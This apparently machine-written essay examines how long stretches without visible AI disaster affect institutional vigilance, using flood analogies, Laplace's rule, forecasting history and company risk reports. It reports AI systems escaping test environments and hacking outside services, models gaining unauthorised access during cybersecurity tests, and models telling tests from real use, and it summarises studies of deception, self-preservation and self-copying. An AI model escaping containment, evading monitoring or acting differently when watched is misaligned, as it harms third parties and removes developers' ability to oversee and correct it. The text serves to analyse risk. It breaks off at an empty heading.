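# How long stretches without visible danger shape institutional vigilance about AI risk

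## Institutional vigilance and quiet periods: the background

Institutional vigilance is the attention, money, staff, rules and authority to act that an organisation devotes to a danger. A quiet period is a stretch in which the organisation sees no harm of the kind it fears. Flood authorities, health ministries, bank supervisors and space agencies have had to stay vigilant through long quiet periods, and laboratories, funders and governments now face the same task with artificial intelligence. For decades people have predicted that AI systems might slip out of human control, and the worst outcomes they predicted have not happened. People disagree about how much care that record justifies. A long calm may mean that the danger was never large, that precautions worked, or that the technology was too weak to do the harm until recently.

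### A village on a river

In a riverside village that has not flooded for forty years, the danger of a flood depends on the rain in the hills, the height of the banks and what people upstream have built or cut down. The villagers' sense of that danger depends on other things, such as whether anyone alive remembers the last flood. Their readiness depends on whether they have sandbags, a working siren and someone who knows where the key to the sluice gate is kept.

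Danger, concern about it and readiness for it can occur in almost any combination. Engineers may have built a dam upstream, so the danger has shrunk and the villagers who stopped buying sandbags are right. Everyone may fear a flood and still have let the sluice rust. Or nobody may think about the river while the siren works perfectly, because a bylaw from the year of the last flood requires the parish to test it every spring. An opinion poll would therefore not show whether the village could cope with high water, nor would inspecting the siren show whether the village needed one.

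Arguments about AI often confuse these questions. People mistakenly treat a company's anxious public statements as proof that it is careful, or its short safety tests as proof that its managers think the danger is small.

### The terms and the history

AI safety work is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially systems their makers cannot control. It includes experiments on how to make models behave as intended, tests of what a malicious user could do with a model, and the drafting of rules for companies that build AI models. Many academics do such research without calling it AI safety, so estimates of the field's size depend on whom they include.

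Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds. There is no agreed test for its arrival, so predictions about it are hard to check. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can lose that status within months, and findings about frontier models become outdated about as quickly.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive, ideally with probabilities, such as an even chance of AGI by 2040. It is not a forecast of disaster, since a person can expect AGI soon and think it harmless. Timelines differ a good deal. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at the same pace or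 speed up dramatically.

AI research began as a field with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many of the people who attended predicted machines as intelligent as humans within a generation. The first of the slumps now known as AI winters began in about 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's results and the British and American governments cut its funding. In the 1980s companies built a billion-dollar industry on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and then investors lost interest again. From 2012 the dominant method was deep learning, in which layered networks learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written instructions. Mass use began with the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.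 By the end of 2025 criminals and state-linked hackers were using AI in real cyberattacks. In 2026 the press also reported that models had escaped from their developers' tests. In July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

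### The worry about loss of control

The central worry, loss of control over AI, is about as old as the field. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing. They define loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others think it implausible.

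The main reason for concern is that developers train these systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what they will learn. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. According to an old argument, a capable system with almost any goal would also have reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist interference, because all of these help it reach the goal. A small training error in such a system could become very hard to correct.

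The main reason for doubt is that nobody has yet seen a system with the combination of abilities this would take. It would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and defeat the people trying to stop it, all outside the laboratory. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the day could not do this. They report that some experts expect no system ever will, or expect monitoring to catch the behaviour first. Their judgement of current systems soon became dated. The length of time agents can work alone had, by their own account, doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the models in the July incident escaped an environment built to contain them.

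*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control would require, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-copying. Three of the authors separately rated each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would carry over to real use. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and the evidence was on balance against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances.

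No study in the review scored highly on how well its findings carry over to real use. According to Uuk and colleagues, one reason is that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. This matters when interpreting a calm stretch, since thin evidence then partly reflects the limits on experiments. The review also stops at models from mid-2025, which it already described as a generation behind.

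### How to observe vigilance

Outsiders cannot easily tell how attentive an organisation is to risk. They can more easily check its spending, its staff, the time it allows for testing, the rules that bind it and who can stop a project, though each of these can mislead on its own.

Money is the most visible sign of vigilance. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest whose figures are often best guesses, lists Coefficient Giving, by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety work, as donating about $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The detailed entry, however, describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, a category that includes more than AI. The bulletin lists the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, as giving nothing in 2025 and an expected $250 million in 2026. In June 2026 the foundation said it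 was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

Part of a company's safety budget is computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring its models uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. The system uses this much every day, whether or not it catches anything, so running it is a better sign of commitment than a single donation. It is also an obvious thing to cut when nothing has happened for a while.

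Staff numbers are a useful check on funding figures. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time people working on AI safety, while the OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named people for its planned quarter of a billion. The full-time workforce at organisations devoted to AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to rough counts that leave out many academics.

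The time companies allow for testing has drawn more complaints than any other indicator. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe its GPT-4 model about seven months before its release in March 2023. By April 2025 the company was allowing only days for safety tests that had once taken months, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed, using an AI model to search and spot-checking the results. The selection below includes METR (a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models), the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio (which tests for biological risks).

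| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

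These figures do not fall steadily, and many companies disclose nothing, so they cannot establish a trend for the industry. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests, and all five periods were shorter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with more time can design methods for the particular model, repeat runs and fix faults in their own tests, and are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Charnock and colleagues also consider how much testers may see, since most can question a model and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings.

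Companies write some of the rules in force for themselves, and legislators impose the others. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and described most such efforts as voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies commonly include promises to halt a model's release or development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI has one document that expresses its own approach and another, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that depends on legal thresholds of computing power. The difference between company policy and law matters in a quiet period because a company can loosen its own policy faster than a legislature can loosen a law.

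Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top management approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel at the company, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. These arrangements suit decisions that take days or weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI described a procedure for decisions that must be made within minutes. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within half an hour that the alarm is false.

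Formal power is the hardest of these indicators to judge. Outsiders can read who may stop a release, but they cannot tell whether that person would do it in a year when nothing had gone wrong and a competitor was about to launch. The indicators also need not move together, since one organisation can be vigilant while another is not. Charitable funders were more than doubling their planned giving in the same winter that British government testers had three working days with a new model.

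### Quiet for whom

Suppose a man reads the river gauge ten miles above a village, and six times in forty years he has seen the water come within a few inches of the top of the bank. If he never phoned the village, those years were a quiet period for the villagers but not for him.

AI developers see a model months before anyone else does, and they keep much of what they learn about its risks to themselves, often for commercial reasons, as Bengio and colleagues point out. They occasionally give outsiders access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before acting. Ministers and charitable funders without such access have to rely on what companies choose or are required to publish, so a month that seems quiet to them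 can be alarming to developers.

Sometimes no danger is reported because nobody is looking for it. OpenAI acknowledged that before the July incident, its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer may look for a dangerous ability and fail to find it. A lack of reports from a developer with such gaps is weaker evidence of safety than a lack of reports from one that monitors everything.

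Whether a period counts as quiet also depends on which harm the institution fears. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, so a police force that worries about those crimes has had no quiet period in recent years. An agency that fears models escaping from a test and breaking into other companies' systems could still call the period quiet in June 2026, before such an incident occurred. For a body concerned only with loss of control in the strict sense, the quiet has continued even through that incident, because OpenAI could still halt the research runs it thought risky, and did so immediately afterwards.

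## What the absence of disaster shows

A period without visible disaster has four possible explanations. There may be no danger. The danger may be real, but the technology is still too weak to cause the harm. Safeguards may be working. Or the danger may already be present and poorly guarded against, and disaster has been avoided by luck.

Each of these explanations produces the same clean record but calls for a different response. A village that never floods because it is on high ground can sell its sandbags, but one that stays dry because of good banks should keep maintaining them. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A weak AI model behind a mediocre filter is harmless for two reasons, and one of them can disappear without anyone noticing.

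In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous uses. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the disclosure by the security blog rud.is, the company then retroactively gave itself a worse rating for the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. No biological catastrophe occurred in those eleven months, but the filter can explain only part of that. Perhaps few people tried, or the models gave those who did too little help.

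### The arithmetic of a clean record

The oldest formula for this problem comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial in which the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising, and assumed that before any evidence every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, an event that has happened s times in n trials has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening on the next trial.

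For a disaster that has never happened, s is zero and the formula becomes 1/(n + 2). If the yearly chance of disaster is p, the probability of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of all possible values of p, each weighted by that probability, is 1/(n + 2).

AI research began seventy years ago, so the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of disaster next year, or about 1.4%. Someone who starts counting at the release of ChatGPT has only four years without a disaster and gets 1 in 6. Both calculations use the formula correctly, and the formula doesn't determine which starting point is right. Its initial assumption is also odd for extreme events, because with no years of evidence it gives a disaster an even chance of happening in the first year.

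The rule of three avoids that assumption by estimating how high the yearly chance could be before so clean a record became surprising. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance, so they set the chance of n clean years, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If 300 patients take a new drug and none dies of it, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 1%.

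Seventy years without a disaster put an upper bound of about 4% on the yearly chance of one, at 95% confidence. The record is compatible with any yearly chance from zero to 4%, and at 4% a disaster would be more likely than not within seventeen years. For the four years since ChatGPT, the upper bound is 75% by the rule of three and 53% by exact calculation, so that record excludes very little.

A third method compares particular hypotheses. Suppose someone starts with even odds between "AI is safe" and "AI has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year". If AI is safe, ten quiet years are certain. If the chance is 2% a year, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. After ten quiet years, the probability of the 2% hypothesis is therefore 0.82/(1 + 0.82), or 45%. After fifty, it is 0.36/(1 + 0.36), or 27%, roughly half its starting value.

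Quiet years are much stronger evidence against bolder claims. If the second hypothesis had put the risk of disaster at 20% a year, ten quiet years would have reduced the hypothesis's probability from 50% to about 10%. Calm therefore quickly weakens the case for expecting disaster almost at once, but hardly affects the case for a small yearly chance.

The absence of disaster is not evidence against a third hypothesis, that AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability that no system has yet reached. If that hypothesis is true, the quiet years were as certain as they would be if AI were safe. In the table, each of the three hypotheses starts with a probability of one third.

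| Hypothesis | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe | 33% | 35% | 42% |
| 2% chance of disaster a year | 33% | 29% | 15% |
| Dangerous only above a capability not yet reached | 33% | 35% | 42% |

As the probability of steady danger falls, the probabilities of the other two possibilities rise by equal amounts. The total probability that AI is dangerous in some way therefore falls only from 67% to 58% in fifty years.

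### Trials of a changing system

Both Laplace's rule and the rule of three assume that every year repeats the same trial. In 1975 no computer program could have escaped human control in any sense that matters, so counting that year as a trial survived is like counting a man's childhood as evidence that he drives safely. The trials have changed fastest in recent years. If the length of time that AI agents can work alone doubles every seven months, it more than triples each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of public models for the evaluators at METR, reports that the capabilities that could speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure. So nobody can say with much confidence how much the current trial differs from the last.

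Suppose one danger has a 0.01% chance of causing disaster in the first year, doubling annually, while another has a steady 2% chance each year. The probability of ten quiet years is 90% for the growing danger and 82% for the steady one. A quiet decade is therefore slight evidence for the growing danger over the steady one, even though the growing danger has a 10% chance of causing disaster in the eleventh year, compared with 2% for the steady one. The formulas can also err in the other direction. Where engineers learn from early accidents, as they did in aviation, the old record makes the present look more dangerous than it is.

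The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, meaning that a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the next more likely. The rule of three is tempting for AI developers because they can count enormous numbers of trials. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work after Claude models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found four such incidents and no others as severe. The rule of three would put the rate of anything worse at no more than about six per billion transcripts.

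That figure would be much too comforting. All four incidents happened in tests built by a single outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One such error can affect a whole batch of trials, so 481 million transcripts contain far fewer than 481 million independent chances for an error. The number of known incidents also depends on which transcripts were searched. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August.

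### The sceptic's list of failed apocalypses

Sceptics of AI danger often appeal to a longer record, the one left by earlier predictions of the end of the world. The American political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear of AI at the end of a century of similar fears. He leaves the conclusion mostly implicit, but the argument has roughly these steps:

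1. For a hundred years, eminent people have predicted the end of civilisation.
2. The predictions failed.
3. They failed because the world is more stable than alarmists suppose, and societies can restrain a dangerous invention when they decide to.
4. The fear of AI is a further instance of the same habit.
5. It therefore deserves little belief.

Mueller has good evidence for the first step. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells said that the end of everything we call life was close at hand, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought a nuclear world war was inevitable. Mueller's example for the third step is the end of the Cold War, which the great powers settled with hardly a shot fired. Alarm then shifted to Japan, China and terrorism, and Mueller writes that when those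 threats subsided, the alarmists "were left with AI".

Others make a similar argument with different examples. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and cites writers in the early 1970s who thought that the earth, now home to eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution, resource exhaustion and global warming to the list.

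The second step is true of the predictions as worded. It is less comforting about the dangers, since the next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, though it did not end European civilisation. The third step is a bigger problem for the argument. If nuclear war has not happened because governments restrained themselves, then the third explanation of a quiet period is correct, and the warnings may have contributed to that restraint. Mueller's findings are strong evidence against Morgenthau's claim that nothing could be done, but not against warnings meant to make people act.

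The length of the list also establishes less than it seems to. Mueller mentions about nine fears. After nine failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives the tenth fear a 1 in 11 chance of coming true, or 9%, which is close to the forecast Mueller finds extravagant, a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. A sceptic can rightly object that Laplace's rule starts from far too high a probability for the end of the world, and that several of the nine fears concern the same war. But then the sceptic's low figure comes mainly from a low starting estimate, and the list adds little to it.

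Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, whether AI belongs on the list. The Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a patient who insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns against taking 100 milligrams, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500. By now the patient regards the doctor as a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had warned only that each dose might be harmful, so the safe doses did not prove the doctor wrong, and the risk rose with each increase.

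The same post describes a case in which the sceptic is right. Before every election, Penny Panic warns that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. They win several times, and democracy survives. There is no reason to expect this danger to grow from one election to the next, so each failed warning counts against her, heavily if she put the chance at 98% and only slightly if she put it at 2%. Failed warnings about weaker AI systems are nearly worthless as evidence if AI resembles the drug, but they count for a good deal if it resembles Penny's elections.

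The drug analogy plainly fits AI's capabilities. Astral Codex Ten argues that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, and by 2026 models were breaking into real companies' computers. The analogy is weaker for human extinction. Every drug is lethal at some dose, but nobody has shown that every sufficiently capable AI escapes control. A sceptic may accept that AI will do serious harm but deny that it will cause human extinction.

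Mueller closes by joking that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can boast that they were 90 percent right. He is partly right that survival would tell us little. Someone who starts out thinking "no danger" and "a 10% chance of extinction within ten years" are equally likely should still give the second a 47% probability after a quiet decade. A single forecast of this kind is nearly impossible to test. That doesn't suggest the 10% was wrong, but it is a good reason to prefer many dated forecasts that outsiders can score together.

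### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Mueller's list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. *Anthropic shadow*, a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in the journal Risk Analysis, generalizes this point. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions under which observers exist, not to the company.

If a thousand inhabited planets each have an even chance of a great asteroid strike in a given age, and nine strikes in ten kill everyone, then about 500 planets escape and another 50 are struck but keep some survivors. Only one in eleven historians on those 550 planets will find a strike in their planet's past, although the true chance was one in two. Deadlier disasters leave fewer survivors to record them, so people who estimate the danger by counting past disasters will put it too low.

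Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if the shadow hides a high rate of catastrophe, humanity probably lives in a world where a sterilising disaster is long overdue and a surprisingly small human action might set it off. He still thinks the natural dangers would probably leave the earth habitable for millions of years.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) denies that the effect biases estimates of catastrophic risk. The planet example shows how the bias can vanish. In the violent universe just described, 500 planets out of a thousand end up with living historians and a clean record. In a calm universe, where only one planet in a hundred suffers a strike, 990 do. A living historian who finds a clean record therefore has evidence for the calm universe, in the ratio 990 to 500. An astronomer who watched the planet from a safe distance and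 saw no strike would use the same ratio. Survivors in the violent universe have emptier records than its strike rate would suggest, but fewer planets there have survivors, and the two effects cancel.

This cancellation works only if people may treat their own survival as evidence, and it is hard to see why they may not. A man who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette has excellent reason to think that the gun was empty, even though he could not have observed his own death. A defender of the anthropic shadow would have to say that he has learned nothing about the gun by surviving.

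The dispute matters little for most decisions about AI, because nearly all the harms that institutions fear would leave plenty of witnesses. If models had caused a bank or a power grid to collapse, people would be alive to report it.

### Evidence that would justify worrying less

It is reasonable to think that AI becomes dangerous only above some threshold, but the claim can easily become impossible to disprove. If someone says that AI will be dangerous once it can work alone for a week, and changes this to a month after systems pass that mark without disaster, no evidence can reduce their worry. The threshold has to be fixed in advance to be useful to a funder or a regulator. Once systems have crossed it, each quiet year is evidence against the claim. If the claim was a 20% chance of disaster for each year above the threshold, five quiet years would reduce confidence in it from 50% to about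 25%. Only years of real use count, since criminals and careless users need time to find out what a model can do.

A lasting halt in the growth of capabilities would also be good evidence, since it would remove the main reason to expect next year to differ from this one. Experiments designed to detect the danger would be good evidence too if they failed to find it. Biologists had to provide such evidence before governments relaxed the early rules on recombinant DNA. The best evidence for safeguards comes from deliberate attempts to defeat them. A monitoring system that has merely never raised an alarm may be broken, but there is some reason to trust one that catches nine out of ten planted faults.

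A lack of reports is informative to the extent that people would otherwise have heard something. METR (2026) used this reasoning in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found the company's own evidence inadequate, but counted it as evidence of low risk that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research. This inference is sound because a company that had automated a field would have had every reason to advertise it. It would be much weaker if the model were concealing its abilities, since that would also lead to a lack of reports. The review also found that Anthropic had wrongly treated missing information as a negative finding on a small scale, by counting one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a survey about the use of its model.

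Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (August 2026) is unusually explicit about why nothing terrible should happen. It divides its case on misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend, into separate claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, which is the immaturity explanation. Another is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, which comes close to saying that there is no danger. The claims about safeguards are cautious. If a model did have such misalignment, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe.

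The report bases its second claim partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so it openly uses the absence of visible disasters as evidence. It also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case good behaviour by last year's model would be poor evidence about this year's.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or to training that had given the models the right aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were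 one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their verdict amounts to the second of the four explanations, that the danger had not matured. This explanation gives the least reason to relax, because capability is what developers are working hardest to increase. A company whose models were merely too weak to do the harm has to make the case again for each stronger model, whereas one whose safeguards had been severely tested could carry over some of its confidence.

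Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its February and August 2026 reports. No catastrophe occurred in that half year, so Laplace's rule would have lowered the estimate slightly. According to rud.is, the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one strong model from another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more private data than the October review. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

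## Missed predictions and what they refute

People have been predicting when machine intelligence will arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Critics of AI safety work cite these missed predictions as proof that the danger was imaginary. Defenders reply that nobody predicted a catastrophe by any particular year. The two sides are often talking about different kinds of claim, and a year without visible danger affects each kind differently.

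### What a forecaster can be wrong about

A forecaster may predict that machines will have a capability by a certain date, such as beating the world chess champion by 1967. A year without disasters has no bearing on such a prediction, because a machine can acquire an ability and do no harm with it. Checking the prediction requires looking at what machines can do.

Quiet years test a forecast that a harm will happen by a certain date. If a forecaster says that AI will certainly cause a blackout before 2030, and none has happened by then, the forecast is false. AI might still cause a blackout in 2035, but the forecaster needs to explain the delay.

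Someone who gives a disaster a 20% chance of happening within five years thinks it probably will not happen in that time, so five years without one count only slightly against the estimate.

A proposed regulatory threshold is not a forecast. In March 2023 the signers of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By August 2025 at least 136 models outperformed GPT-4 on a composite of leading tests, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, and no catastrophe had followed. This does not refute the signers, just as one safe drive at forty miles an hour does not refute a limit of thirty. A council sets a speed limit by weighing the time drivers lose against the lives it expects to save over many journeys. The record of those 136 models is still relevant to where the threshold should be, since it suggests that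 a permanent ban at GPT-4's level would have sacrificed a great deal and prevented little visible harm up to 2025.

The word "timeline" can refer to several events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the date when a system with given abilities exists from the dates when it changes the physical world, when human decisions no longer matter, and when everyone is dead. Years could pass between the first and the last. Listeners can easily mistake a prediction of "superintelligence by 2027" for one of "extinction by 2027".

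### The early dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their original sources for the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, thinks people often exaggerate the second prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. This only partly defends Simon, because he was explaining who would do which work most cheaply, and he could expect people to keep jobs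 that machines were able to do. His claim about what machines would be capable of was still wrong in 1980.

I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, revised his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed, but Good did more than push his forecast back a year every year. His estimate of the remaining wait grew from sixteen years in 1962 to twenty-four in 1970, as one would expect of someone learning that the problem was hard.

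The most extreme quotation of the period is doubtful. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as nearly ready to roam the moon when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had believed it would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of his saying so before 1981. Minsky was still optimistic, even if he was misquoted. In 1967 he had written under his own name that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

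Muehlhauser concludes that AI was hyped between 1956 and 1973, but less than people commonly claim. Most of the computer scientists who answered a 1972 survey already thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems and hardly at all about human-level intelligence. He also found that about 70% of the forecasts in a well-known collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A sceptic who counts every forecast as a separate failure therefore counts the shared opinions of a few groups many times.

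Simon and Minsky promised that machines would gain new abilities, and neither forecast a disaster. Their errors are good evidence that leading researchers can misjudge dates by decades, so a funder should be wary of relying entirely on one predicted year. They provide almost no evidence about whether a machine with the promised abilities would be safe.

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations devoted to AI safety, expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would by default kill everyone. Two years later he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel described these and other misses in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, and argued that people in the field gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's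 very high estimates of the risk. Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had been very young, had long since abandoned those views, and deserved credit for taking AI seriously when few others did. These are reasonable objections to a verdict on his whole career, but Garfinkel was asking how far to defer to his confidence. A record of confident misses is relevant to that question whether or not AI is dangerous.

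### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts have also greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she put the same questions to a new panel. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares both sets of answers with events up to 2023. The first panel did well, with six milestones arriving later than its median dates and six earlier. For the second panel, nine arrived earlier and none later. The experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

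AI had already reached some of the nine milestones. The 2022 panel expected a program to beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the second survey closed and met five milestones that the experts had placed between four and ten years away.

Alexander suspects that many experts were picking a number of years that sounded respectable. Charles Platt once observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience but too distant to embarrass the forecaster. In the six years between Grace's surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if the experts had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. Their answers also depended on the wording. They expected machines to outperform workers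 at every task by 2061, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automated until 2138, although Grace had meant the two questions to be equivalent.

One of the largest errors was in mathematics. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it in 2037. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month in the autumn of 2026. The 2016 forecast was therefore forty years too late, and the 2022 forecast was eleven years too late.

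People who worry about AI sometimes underestimate how fast it will advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They forecast a score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were somewhat too optimistic about a test of software repair. But they expected a score of 62% on a set of professional hacking problems, and the best model reached 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

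The forecasters most clearly overestimated how far the public would share their concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They underestimated both the hacking ability and the revenue.

### Scoring a forecast that did not come true

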